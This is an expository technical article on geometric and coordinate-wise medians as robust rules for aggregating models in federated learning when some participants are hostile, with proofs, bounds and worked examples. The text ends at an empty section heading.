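# Geometric Medians and Repeated Medians for Combining Model Parameters under Attack

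## Combining locally trained models when some senders are hostile

The geometric median of a set of points is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Statisticians use it to locate the middle of a data set. Since 2014, machine-learning researchers have also used it to combine models trained by different parties on their own data, because it limits how far a minority of those parties can shift the combined model. The plain average, the usual way to combine such models, has no such limit.

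### Training in many places, averaging in one

Federated learning is an arrangement in which phones or other holders of private data train one model together while the data stay where they are. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave it its name and its basic algorithm. In each round a server sends the current parameter vector $w_t$, the list of all the numbers that define the model, to $n$ participants. Participant $i$ trains on its own data for a while and returns the parameter vector it ends up with, its local model $w_i$. The server then computes

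$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i w_i ,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\text{examples held by } i}{\text{examples held by all } n}.$$

Any function that turns the $n$ submitted vectors into one is an aggregation rule. This one is a weighted mean.

The average of two neural networks need not be a good network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks, each on its own 600 images. Averaging gave a bad model when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, the average had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Every round of federated learning has this advantage because it begins from a shared $w_t$. Medians also depend on the shared start, since they too return a point somewhere among the local models, and that point has to be a good model.

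In an older style of distributed training, participants send gradients instead. The gradient $g_i$ is the direction in parameter space in which participant $i$'s loss rises fastest at $w_t$. The server averages the gradients and takes one step, $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\sum_i\alpha_i g_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If each participant takes that step itself and sends $w_i=w_t-\eta g_i$, the weighted mean of these local models is the same $w_{t+1}$. McMahan and colleagues started from this identity and then let participants take many steps before reporting. From the second step on, each participant computes its gradient at a different point, so the two schemes no longer give the same result.

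The identity also holds for the geometric median. Shifting and rescaling a set of points shifts and rescales their median in the same way, so after a single local step the median of the models is $w_t$ minus $\eta$ times the median of the gradients. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, call the two approaches "irreconcilably different", which is fair when models take many local steps but too strong when they take only one. They prefer to send parameters because extra local computation makes more progress per message, and because assumptions about how parameters are distributed can be easier to interpret than assumptions about gradients. Much of the theory in the literature concerns gradients and does not automatically carry over to models that have trained locally for many steps.

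### What "Byzantine" allows

McMahan and colleagues set aside the case of participants that send corrupted updates. Research on that case took its worst case from distributed computing: the Byzantine participant, which may send the server any vector. An honest participant follows the protocol and sends what it computed. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) traces the term "Byzantine" to work by Lamport and others in 1982.

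Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, assume that Byzantine participants know the aggregation rule and the vectors that everybody else proposes, and that they can coordinate. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, assume a stronger attacker that also knows all the training data and the server's random bits, so the server gains nothing by averaging a random subset of the submissions. This attacker may also control different machines in different rounds.

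The attacker's power is limited. The server is reliable, the honest participants' vectors arrive unaltered, and at most $f$ of the $n$ participants are Byzantine. Chen and colleagues assume that the server knows this upper bound. In the scheme of Blanchard and colleagues, an attacker gains nothing by staying silent, because the server replaces the missing vector with a zero vector, which the attacker could have sent anyway.

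Hardly any real attacker would know this much, but the assumption is useful because a guarantee against such an attacker also covers milder problems. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the paper by Blanchard and colleagues, lists software bugs, network asynchrony and biased local data as causes of Byzantine failure, alongside deliberate attack.

### One sender controls the average

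Against such a participant the mean fails completely, and the proof takes one line. Let the rule be any fixed linear combination $\sum_i\lambda_i w_i$ with non-zero coefficients, let participant $n$ be hostile, and let $U$ be the vector it wants the server to adopt. It sends

$$w_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i w_i\Big).$$

Substituting this into the combination cancels every honest term and leaves $U$. Blanchard and colleagues give this result as their first lemma. For the plain mean, $\lambda_i=1/n$ and the hostile vector is $nU$ minus the sum of the honest ones. Reweighting doesn't help, because a small $\lambda_n$ only makes the required vector longer, and the threat model doesn't restrict its length. The server would have to set $\lambda_n$ to zero, which requires knowing who is hostile.

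A sender who knows nothing about the other vectors can still drag the mean as far as it likes in any direction, but it can't choose exactly where the mean lands. Statisticians measure this vulnerability with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of inputs an attacker must control to move the output arbitrarily far. For the mean, one input is enough whatever $n$ is, so the breakdown point is $1/n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows.

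Discarding very long vectors limits how far hostile senders can shift the result, but the limit may still be large. Yin and colleagues point out that Byzantine messages of moderate size are hard to detect and can still cause a significant loss of performance. They also note that a server that ignores all messages and always outputs zero is immune to attack but useless. A combining rule therefore has to resist the hostile vectors while still using information from the honest ones.

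### The ordinary median and its two extensions

For single numbers, the classical choice is the median, which is the middle value after sorting. With an even count, any point between the two middle values is a median, and the usual choice is their midpoint. The median of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, and it stays 2 if someone replaces the 3 with 1000. More generally, Chen and colleagues state that if more than half of the values lie in an interval $[-r,r]$, so does the median.

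The median also minimises $\sum_i|z-x_i|$, the total distance to the data. If a candidate $z$ has $L$ values to its left and $R$ to its right, moving it slightly to the right by $\delta$ changes the total distance by $\delta(L-R)$. This change depends on how many values lie on each side, not on how far away they are. Moving $z$ towards the side with more values therefore reduces the total until the two counts balance.

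Vectors have no sorted order, so one must decide which of these two descriptions to extend. Extending the first gives the coordinate-wise median. For submitted vectors $w_1,\dots,w_n$ its $k$-th coordinate is

$$m_k=\operatorname{med}\{w_{1,k},\dots,w_{n,k}\},$$

where $w_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th coordinate of $w_i$. The idea goes back at least to 1902, when, as *Multivariate Medians for Image and Shape Analysis* (2019) recounts, Hayford took medians of geographical coordinates to find an approximate centre of the United States population. It is cheap and easy to analyse. Its drawback, which Baringhaus and Grübel (2022), in *The quarter median*, describe as well known, is that the answer depends on the choice of axes. Take the three points (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). Their coordinate-wise median is (0,0). Turn the axes by 45 degrees, take the medians along the new axes and translate back, and the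 same three points give (0.5,0.5). How much this should trouble anyone in machine learning is debatable, since a parameter vector comes with natural axes, one for each parameter, and nobody has to rotate them.

Extending the second description gives the geometric median. With fixed non-negative weights $\alpha_i$ it is

$$\operatorname{GM}(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\arg\min_{z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\lVert z-w_i\rVert ,$$

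where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is ordinary Euclidean distance. Setting all weights equal gives the unweighted version; in federated learning the weights are usually the same data shares as in the weighted mean. The minimiser is unique whenever the weights are positive and the points do not all lie on one line. Rotating the axes leaves every distance unchanged, so the median stays put. (Statisticians also call it the spatial median or the $L^1$-median. The second name misleads: the coordinate-wise median is the one that minimises total $L^1$ distance, the sum of absolute differences over coordinates.)

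As Chen and colleagues note, replacing each distance in this formula by its square turns the minimiser into the mean. The whole difference in robustness comes from that square. Away from the submitted vectors, the slope of $\alpha_i\lVert z-w_i\rVert$ has length $\alpha_i$, however far away $w_i$ is. The slope of $\alpha_i\lVert z-w_i\rVert^2$ has length $2\alpha_i\lVert z-w_i\rVert$, so a remote vector pulls harder the more remote it is. If the geometric median does not coincide with a submitted vector, the pulls there cancel:

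$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\frac{w_i-z}{\lVert w_i-z\rVert}=0 .$$

If the geometric median coincides with some $w_j$, the pulls of all the others add up to a vector no longer than $\alpha_j$. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Fermat-Torricelli problem* describes a physical device that solves the planar case. A board has a hole at each point, with a string passing through each hole. The strings are tied together on top, and a weight hangs from each one below. The knot comes to rest at the weighted geometric median. Moving a hole farther from the knot in the same direction lengthens its string but leaves the hanging weight unchanged.

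A rule that uses squared distances can be vulnerable even if it looks more cautious than taking the mean. Blanchard and colleagues consider a server that picks the submitted vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. For $n$ submissions, that sum equals a constant plus $n$ times the squared distance to the mean of all submissions, so the server always picks the submission nearest the mean. Two colluding participants can exploit this. One sends a distant vector to shift the mean, and the other sends the resulting mean, which the server then picks.

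### Four models on a plane

A two-parameter model is enough to compare the rules. Three honest participants send (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and a hostile one sends (10,10). The mean of the honest models is (1/3,1/3), and the mean of all four is (2.75,2.75), far from anything an honest participant sent.

The geometric median of the four points can be found by hand. The points form a convex quadrilateral whose diagonals run from (0,0) to (10,10) and from (1,0) to (0,1). For any point $z$, the distances from $z$ to the two ends of a diagonal add up to at least the diagonal's length, with equality only if $z$ lies on that diagonal. The total distance to the four points is therefore smallest where the diagonals cross, at (0.5,0.5). If the hostile participant sends (1000,1000) instead of (10,10), the diagonals still cross there.

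| Rule | Three honest models only | Hostile model at (10,10) | Hostile model at (1000,1000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.333, 0.333) | (2.75, 2.75) | (250.25, 250.25) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Geometric median | (0.211, 0.211) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The hostile model still affects the medians. It moves the geometric median from about (0.211,0.211) to (0.5,0.5), but placing it farther out along the same line would not increase the effect. The sender can still choose the direction, and sending (−10,−10) would have put the geometric median at (0,0). The first column also shows a drawback unrelated to attacks. Even when all participants are honest, a median generally differs from the mean, so using one in place of the mean slightly changes the result.

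### Where the rule came from

Pierre de Fermat put the three-point problem to Evangelista Torricelli in a private letter, and Torricelli's student Viviani published the solution in 1659, according to *Viviani Polytopes and Fermat Points* (2010). The Encyclopedia of Mathematics dates Fermat's question to 1643 and credits the four-point case to Fagnano and the weighted three-point case to Launhardt in 1872. The economist Alfred Weber treated the weighted problem with more than three points in his 1909 work on where to locate industry, and statisticians recognised the minimiser as a kind of median in the 1920s. Endre Weiszfeld published the standard iteration for computing it in 1937. Beck and Sabach (2014), in *Weiszfeld's Method*, recount that he wanted a theorem rather than an algorithm, and that others reinvented the method several times before his paper was recognised in the 1960s.

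Feng, Xu and Mannor (2015) were the first to use the geometric median to combine locally learned parameters, in *Distributed Robust Learning*, which first circulated in 2014. They split a contaminated data set over $k$ machines, ran a robust learning algorithm on each and took the geometric median of the $k$ resulting parameter vectors, all in one round. They were as concerned about corrupt data as about bad machines. If the learning algorithm fails once a fraction $\lambda^*$ of its data is corrupt, an adversary can defeat averaging by making the algorithm fail on one machine, which takes corrupting only a fraction $\lambda^*/k$ of the whole data set. With the geometric median, the adversary has to make it fail on about half the machines, which takes at least $\lambda^*/2$.

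In 2017, Chen and colleagues applied the geometric median to gradients instead of finished models. They objected that combining finished models only once requires each machine to hold far more examples than the model has parameters, and a phone will not hold that many. In each round of their method, the server divides the incoming gradients into groups, averages each group, and takes one step using the geometric median of those averages. In 2018, Yin and colleagues used the coordinate-wise median of gradients.

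Pillutla and colleagues brought the weighted geometric median of parameters to federated learning in a paper posted in 2019 and published in 2022. Federated systems often use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only an average of the participants' vectors. Their method therefore approximates the median through a few successive secure averages, which requires about three times as much communication as plain averaging. This narrows the threat model, because a corrupted participant may substitute any vector for its local model but must then follow the averaging protocol. Pillutla and colleagues state that no rule built from secure averages can withstand fully Byzantine participants. The likely reason, given the algebra for the mean, is that each call returns an average that a participant can set by lying during the call.

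## How far a minority can move the geometric median

In the four-model example, the hostile sender gained nothing by sending a more distant vector. More generally, hostile senders can move the geometric median only a limited distance if they hold less than half of the total weight, however many models and dimensions there are. The limit depends on their share of the weight and on how closely the honest models agree.

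### Breakdown at one half

The breakdown point shows only whether there is a limit to how far an attacker can move the result, not how large that limit is. For weighted rules, *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa, 2026) counts the attacker's share of the total weight instead of its share of the inputs, so the breakdown point of a weighted mean is its smallest positive weight. The geometric median with equal weights has a breakdown point of $\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor/n$, which is one half for even $n$ and slightly more for odd $n$.

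An attacker with half the weight has full control of the geometric median. Suppose senders with at least half the weight all submit the same vector $U$. Moving from $U$ by a distance $\delta$ raises the hostile part of the total distance by at least $\delta/2$ and lowers the honest part by at most $\delta/2$. No move reduces the total, so $U$ is a geometric median wherever the attacker puts it. Control depends on weight rather than the number of senders. If the server weights models by data share and cannot check how much data each participant holds, one participant can reach half the weight by overstating its share.

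Some rules never break down, such as always outputting zero. To exclude them, statisticians require translation equivariance, which means that adding a vector $v$ to every submission must add $v$ to the output. Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw showed in 1991 that no translation-equivariant rule has a higher breakdown point than the geometric median, and Bonnet-Weill and colleagues extend their argument to more general spaces.

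Let $F$ be a translation-equivariant rule and $X$ a list of $n$ vectors, and suppose that replacing up to half of them (rounded up) never moves $F(X)$ by more than $M$. Make a new list $Y$ by adding $v$ to each vector in the second half of $X$. Since $Y$ differs from $X$ only in the second half, $F(Y)$ lies within $M$ of $F(X)$. But $Y$ differs from the fully shifted list $X+v$ only in the first half, so by equivariance $F(Y)$ also lies within $M$ of $F(X)+v$. Hence $\lVert v\rVert\le 2M$. Since $v$ can be arbitrarily long, no such bound $M$ exists. In effect, the server cannot tell which half of $Y$ is honest.

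A breakdown point of one half is therefore the best available, but it is a weak guarantee. As Bonnet-Weill and colleagues point out, it ensures only that the damage a minority can do is bounded. The deviation constant measures how large that damage can be. It is the factor $C$ such that, whenever all honest vectors lie within $r$ of a point, the output lies within $Cr$ of that point.

### A bound from the triangle inequality

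Let $m$ be the unweighted geometric median of $n$ submitted models, $f$ of them hostile, with $f<n/2$. Let $p$ be any point and write $D=\lVert m-p\rVert$. Since $m$ minimises the total distance,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\lVert m-w_i\rVert-\lVert p-w_i\rVert\big)\le 0 .$$

For an honest model, the triangle inequality gives $\lVert m-w_i\rVert\ge D-\lVert p-w_i\rVert$, so its term in the sum is at least $D-2\lVert p-w_i\rVert$. For a hostile model the term is at least $-D$, wherever the model lies. Adding these up and rearranging gives

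$$D\;\le\;\frac{2}{n-2f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\lVert w_i-p\rVert .$$

If every honest model lies within $r$ of $p$, the sum is at most $(n-f)r$, and therefore

$$D\le C r,\qquad C=\frac{2(n-f)}{n-2f}.$$

*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) uses this constant for the geometric median of gradients, with an extra term when the median is computed only approximately. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) proves the bound much as above. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it works in any norm, provided that the median minimises total distance in that norm. With unequal weights, $C=2(1-a)/(1-2a)$, where $a$ is the attackers' share of the total weight.

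The bound holds for every choice of $p$ at once, including the ideal model and the honest mean, and the server does not need to know $p$. The proof also does not depend on why a vector lies far from $p$, so an honest model that trained badly can count towards $f$, which allows a smaller $r$ for the rest. Feng and colleagues use a bound of this type in this way. If each machine's estimate is more than $\varepsilon$ from the true parameters with probability at most one in a thousand, they allow up to 22% of the estimates to be bad, whether through bad luck or corruption. The geometric median then lies within $1.04\,\varepsilon$ of the truth, with a failure probability that shrinks exponentially in the number of machines.

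The triangle inequality can't deliver a figure as low as 1.04, since its constant is at least 2 even when nobody is hostile.

### A sharper bound from angles

Feng and colleagues take their constant from Lemma 2.1 of Stanislav Minsker's *Geometric Median and Robust Estimation in Banach Spaces* (2015). The constant holds for Euclidean distance, where angles are defined, and follows from the balance of pulls at the median.

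Suppose that all honest models lie within $r$ of $p$ and that $D>r$ (if $D\le r$, there is nothing to prove). Let $u$ be the unit vector pointing from $m$ to $p$, and $e_i$ the unit vector pointing from $m$ to $w_i$. Seen from $m$, the ball of radius $r$ around $p$ fills a cone around $u$ whose half-angle $\theta$ satisfies $\sin\theta=r/D$. Every honest model lies inside that cone, so $e_i\cdot u\ge\cos\theta$. For a hostile model, $e_i\cdot u$ is at least $-1$. The pulls at the median cancel, so

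$$0=\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i\cdot u\;\ge\;(n-f)\cos\theta-f ,$$

and therefore $\cos\theta\le f/(n-f)=a/(1-a)$, where $a=f/n$. If $m$ coincides with $k$ submitted models, those must be hostile, because honest ones lie closer to $p$. The remaining pulls then add up to a vector of length at most $k$, which leads to the same inequality. It follows that $\sin^2\theta\ge 1-a^2/(1-a)^2=(1-2a)/(1-a)^2$, and since $D=r/\sin\theta$,

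$$D\;\le\;\frac{1-a}{\sqrt{1-2a}}\;r\;=\;\sqrt{1+\frac{a^2}{1-2a}}\;r .$$

The second form shows that a small minority can do little, because the constant is about $1+a^2/2$ for small $a$. With ten participants, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Hostile participants out of 10 | Triangle bound | Euclidean bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.006 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 1.033 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.107 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.342 |

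Both constants grow without limit as the hostile share approaches one half, but the triangle bound grows much faster. With 500 hostile senders among 1,001, the triangle bound is 1,002 and the Euclidean bound is about 15.8.

The difference also affects results that depend on these constants. Xie and colleagues prove that the median of noisy gradients points, on average, in a direction that lowers the loss, provided that the noise is small enough relative to the true gradient. With 20 participants of whom 6 are hostile, a setting from their experiments, the root-mean-square noise must stay below about a thirteenth of the true gradient's length. Using the Euclidean constant in the same proof raises the limit to about a quarter.

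The Euclidean bound can't be improved in general. Equality requires every honest model to sit on the edge of the cone, where a line from $m$ just touches the ball, with the sideways pulls cancelling. For ten participants, four of them hostile, take $p=(0,0)$ and $r=1$. Put three honest models at (0.745, 0.667) and three at (0.745, −0.667), and let all four hostile senders submit (5, 0). At the point (1.342, 0), each honest model pulls back towards the origin with a force of 2/3 along the axis. Together they pull with a force of 4, which exactly balances the four hostile pulls. The geometric median is (1.342, 0), at the largest distance the bound permits. (An odd number of honest models, three or more, needs a third dimension, where one can space them evenly around a circle.)

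The hostile senders can produce the same median from any point on the axis from (1.342, 0) outwards, so they don't need to go as far as (5, 0). If they all submit (1.342, 0), each hostile model lies 0.894 from every honest one, while the two honest groups lie 1.333 apart. An outlier check based on distance would therefore be unlikely to flag the hostile group.

### Error measured against the honest mean

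The deviation constant uses the distance of the farthest honest model. Convergence proofs usually need something else, namely the error relative to the honest mean, which is what the server would have computed without an attack. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a definition for this purpose. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ vectors and any group $S$ of $n-f$ of them with mean $\bar w_S$,

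$$\lVert F(w_1,\dots,w_n)-\bar w_S\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{\kappa}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert w_i-\bar w_S\rVert^2 .$$

The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the variance within the group. The inequality has to hold for every group because the server cannot identify the honest one.

The geometric median's constant comes straight from the triangle proof. Setting $p=\bar w_S$ in the inequality with the sum of honest distances shows that the median lies within $2(n-f)/(n-2f)$ times the average honest distance from the honest mean. Squaring both sides, and using the fact that the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, gives

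$$\kappa=4\Big(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\Big)^2=4\Big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\Big)^2 .$$

The same constant applies to the coordinate-wise median. In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the inequality holds for each coordinate, and squared errors add across coordinates.

Angles improve this constant too. Let $\rho_i$ be the distance of honest model $i$ from the honest mean, let $V$ be the average of $\rho_i^2$, and let $u$ now point from the median to the honest mean. Then $e_i\cdot u\ge 1-2\rho_i^2/D^2$ for every honest model. When $\rho_i<D$ this follows from the cone, because $\sqrt{1-x}\ge 1-2x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. When $\rho_i\ge D$ the right-hand side is $-1$ or less. The balance of pulls then requires $(n-f)(1-2V/D^2)\le f$, or

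$$D^2\;\le\;\frac{2(n-f)}{n-2f}\,V .$$

So $\kappa=2\big(1+f/(n-2f)\big)$ is enough. With four hostile participants out of ten, this lowers $\kappa$ from 36 to 6. The result again applies to the coordinate-wise median.

No rule can bring $\kappa$ down to zero. Allouah and colleagues prove this with $n-f$ participants that submit the number 0 and $f$ that submit 1. If the zeros are the honest group, their variance is zero, and the rule has to output exactly 0. But the honest group might instead consist of all $f$ ones and $n-2f$ of the zeros. Its mean is $f/(n-f)$ and its variance is $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$. The output 0 then has a squared error of $f^2/(n-f)^2$, and dividing this by the variance gives the universal lower bound

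$$\kappa\;\ge\;\frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

This lower bound tends to zero as hostile participants become rare, but a median's constant $\kappa$ does not. Suppose half of the honest participants submit −1, the other half submit +1, and the hostile ones submit +1. The honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1, but most of the submitted values are +1, so the median is +1 and $\kappa$ must be at least 1. An odd number of honest participants lowers this minimum slightly, to 0.998 with one hostile participant among 1,000. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Allouah and colleagues prove that it has $\kappa=\frac{6f}{n-2f}\big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\big)$, which is about 0.006 in the same case.

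| Hostile participants out of 10 | Geometric median, Allouah and colleagues | Geometric median, angle argument | Trimmed mean | Lower bound for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.06 | 2.25 | 0.84 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 7.11 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 12.25 | 3.5 | 7.88 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 36 | 6 | 36 | 2 |

Except in the last column, the entries are guarantees rather than measured worst cases, so a smaller entry doesn't prove that a rule is better. The floor for medians does prove that the trimmed mean has an advantage when attackers are rare. In that example, the attacker only breaks a tie. Most of the error comes from disagreement among the honest participants, because a median lands on one group's value where the mean would fall between the two.

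Some later work drops the squares. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness*, require that

$$\lVert F(w_1,\dots,w_n)-\bar w\rVert\;\le\;\frac{\kappa}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal G}\lVert w_i-\bar w\rVert ,$$

where $\mathcal G$ is the set of honest participants and $\bar w$ is their mean. They find the linear form more natural for their setting, in which the curvature of the loss may grow with the gradient. For the geometric median, the triangle proof already has this form one step before the squaring, with $\kappa=2(n-f)/(n-2f)$. The same inequality therefore gives $\kappa=6$ in the unsquared definition and $\kappa=36$ in the squared one for four hostile participants out of ten, and anyone comparing constants across papers has to check which definition applies. The unsquared form is the stronger of the two. A rule that satisfies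 it with some $\kappa$ automatically satisfies the squared form with $\kappa^2$, while the converse fails when a few honest models lie much farther out than the rest.

### Convex hulls, boxes and balls

Researchers in distributed computing instead define a region that depends only on the honest vectors and require the output to lie inside it. They call this requirement a validity condition.

Under the classical choice, convex validity, the output must be a weighted average of the honest vectors. All such averages together form the convex hull of those vectors. Since any $n-f$ of the submitted vectors might be the honest ones, the output has to lie in the convex hull of every group of that size. Helly's theorem states that convex sets in $d$ dimensions have a point in common if every $d+1$ of them do. Each group leaves out $f$ vectors, so $d+1$ groups together leave out at most $(d+1)f$. If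 $n>(d+1)f$, any $d+1$ groups share a vector, so all the hulls have a point in common, and that point is a safe output. If $n=(d+1)f$, there may be no such point. For example, when $f$ vectors sit at each corner of a simplex (a triangle in the plane, a tetrahedron in space), leaving out one corner confines the hull to the opposite face, and the faces have no point in common. Convex validity thus requires $f<n/(d+1)$, which is impractical in high dimension. A model with a million parameters would need more than a million participants to withstand a single hostile one.

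The geometric median tolerates far more hostile participants than this, so it must sometimes leave the honest hull. Cambus and colleagues give an example with $n=3f+1$, in which $f+1$ models lie at (0, 0), $f$ at (1, 0) and $f$ at (0, 1). For $f=3$ the geometric median is about (0.053, 0.053). If the three models at (0, 1) are hostile, the honest hull is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the median lies just above it. Honest models pull a point on the segment only along its length, so between the ends nothing opposes a sideways hostile pull until the median has left the line. Neural networks are always in this position, because a hundred honest models span at most 99 of the million or so dimensions and their hull has no thickness in the others.

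Box validity is a weaker condition that requires only that each coordinate of the output lie between the smallest and largest honest values of that coordinate. The coordinate-wise median satisfies it whenever $f<n/2$, because a middle value either is honest or has honest values on both sides. The geometric median does not satisfy it, since the honest box in the example just given is that same flat segment. However, a corner of the box may lie as far as $\sqrt d$ times the honest radius from the centre, so the Euclidean guarantee from box validity alone weakens as the dimension grows.

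Cambus and colleagues instead propose using the minimum enclosing ball, the smallest ball that contains all honest vectors. Exact validity requires the output to lie in this ball, and relaxed validity requires it to lie within $c$ times the ball's radius $r$ of its centre. The honest mean also lies in the ball, so the output of a rule with factor $c$ is at most $(c+1)r$ from that mean. They show that exact validity is impossible for $n\le(d+1)f-d$ when $f\ge d-1$, which is nearly the same limit as for convex validity. Relaxed validity needs only $f<n/2$.

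For the geometric median they prove the factor $2(n-f)/(n-2f)$, which is the triangle bound with $p$ at the centre of the ball. They also show that the factor can't be as low as 1.08. Their counterexample has $f-2$ models at each of (1, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 0), and single models at (0, 0), (4, 0) and a remote point $(2,x)$. When $f$ is large the single models hardly matter, and the median lies close to (2, 0.423), where the directions to the three groups are 120 degrees apart. If the honest models are those at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), their smallest ball has centre (1, 0) and radius 1, and the median is 1.086 from that centre. No rule achieves exact validity here, because the honest models could also be those at (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 0), or those at (1, 1), (3, 1) and $(2,x)$. The ball for the second set touches the first ball only at (2, 0), and the ball for the third set excludes that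 point.

The hostile share in the counterexample is about one third, for which the bound of Cambus and colleagues is 4. But their condition uses Euclidean distance, so the angle argument applies with $p$ at the centre of the ball and shows that the factor is at most 1.155. This bound is tight for large $n$. The configuration of touching lines nearly attains it once a single honest model moves to the opposite side of the ball, at $(-r,0)$. Moving that model makes the full ball the smallest one that contains all the honest vectors, and one model among many barely changes the balance of pulls.

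The sharper constant also reverses the comparison between the geometric median and minimum-diameter averaging. Minimum-diameter averaging finds the $n-f$ submitted vectors with the smallest maximum distance between any two, and returns their mean. Cambus and colleagues prove a factor of $1+2f/(n-f)$ for it. For one to four hostile participants out of ten, that is 1.22, 1.5, 1.86 and 2.33. These values are worse than the Euclidean bound for the geometric median, which rises from 1.006 to 1.342, but better than their own bound for the geometric median, which rises from 2.25 to 6.

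They also construct an optimal rule, MinMax-MEB. It computes the smallest ball around every group of $n-f$ submitted vectors, then picks the point that overshoots these balls least, relative to each ball's radius. Their bound on its factor simplifies to $\sqrt{2k/(k+1)}$, where $k$ is the smaller of the dimension and the number of groups minus one. In the plane this is 1.155, and in any dimension it stays below $\sqrt2\approx1.414$, for every $f<n/2$.

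The Euclidean bound for the geometric median is also below $\sqrt2$ when the hostile share is under $\sqrt2-1$, or about 41%. In that range, the bound improves the guarantee for MinMax-MEB as well, because the optimal rule could pick the geometric median and so can do no worse. Above 41%, the optimal rule has the better guarantee, and the difference is large close to one half. With 500 hostile senders among 1,001, the optimal rule's factor is below 1.415, compared with 15.8 for the geometric median.

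The rule is hard to compute at scale because it needs a ball for each group. Ten participants, four of them hostile, form 210 groups, but a hundred participants, thirty of them hostile, form about $3\times10^{25}$. When 30% of participants are hostile, the geometric median already guarantees a factor of 1.107 without computing these balls.

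## What a minority can still achieve

A minority can move the geometric median only a limited distance, but within that distance it can put the median exactly where it wants. The distance is large when the honest models are widely spread, as they tend to be when models have many parameters. Participants who don't intend to harm the shared model can do the same to bring it closer to their own preferences.

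### Holding the median in place

The balance of unit pulls at the geometric median also determines which points attackers can reach. Suppose that $f$ attackers want the unweighted median at a point $z$ where no honest model lies. The honest pulls at $z$ add up to

$$R(z)=\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\frac{w_i-z}{\lVert w_i-z\rVert}.$$

The attackers' pulls add up to a vector of length at most $f$, so the attackers can succeed only if $\lVert R(z)\rVert\le f$. If this condition holds, they succeed by all submitting $z$, because $f$ submissions at the same point can balance any pull of length up to $f$. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) derives the same set of reachable points for a single voter.

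In the earlier example with honest models at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), one hostile sender can move the geometric median to any point in the triangle with these corners, but not outside it. The combined pull of the three honest models is weaker than the sender's pull of 1 inside the triangle and stronger outside it. For instance, if the sender submits (1,0), the server adopts the honest model at that point and ignores the other two.

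### Why more parameters give attackers more room

Suppose honest models differ by independent noise of size $s$ in each of $d$ coordinates. Each model then lies about $s\sqrt d$ from the honest mean. The deviation constant multiplies this distance, so the permitted shift grows with $\sqrt d$.

Attackers can actually achieve this growth. Take a point at distance $D$ from the honest mean in some direction. In high dimension the noise is almost perpendicular to any one direction, so each honest model pulls back towards the mean with a force of about $D/\sqrt{D^2+s^2d}$, and the sideways pulls cancel. With $a=f/n$, the attackers can hold the median there as long as

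$$(n-f)\,\frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2+s^2d}}\le f,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad D\le\frac{a}{\sqrt{1-2a}}\;s\sqrt d .$$

If 10% of participants are hostile, the largest shift is $0.11\,s\sqrt d$, or about $112\,s$ for a million parameters. A distance check would again miss the hostile vectors, because they lie closer to every honest model (about $1.006\,s\sqrt d$) than the honest models lie to each other (about $1.41\,s\sqrt d$).

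Attackers can spread this shift over all coordinates, moving each by about a ninth of the honest noise, or put all $112\,s$ into a single coordinate. The coordinate-wise median prevents the second attack. With normally distributed noise and 10% hostile participants, it moves by at most about $0.14\,s$ in any coordinate. But if attackers push every coordinate at once, the total shift is about $0.14\,s\sqrt d$, slightly more than for the geometric median.

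The choice of direction makes the shift more harmful than its length suggests. Near a minimum, the loss rises by half the curvature in the direction of a displacement times the squared length of that displacement. Honest noise points in all directions, so the average curvature $\bar\lambda$ determines its cost, whereas attackers can choose the direction with the largest curvature $\lambda_{\max}$. The loss they add, relative to the loss that one honest model's noise adds, is

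$$\frac{a^2}{1-2a}\cdot\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\bar\lambda}.$$

The first factor is only 0.0125 when 10% of participants are hostile. But if the sharpest direction is a thousand times as curved as the average one, the attackers add 12.5 times as much loss as the noise in a single honest model does.

### From limited control of gradients to full control of the model

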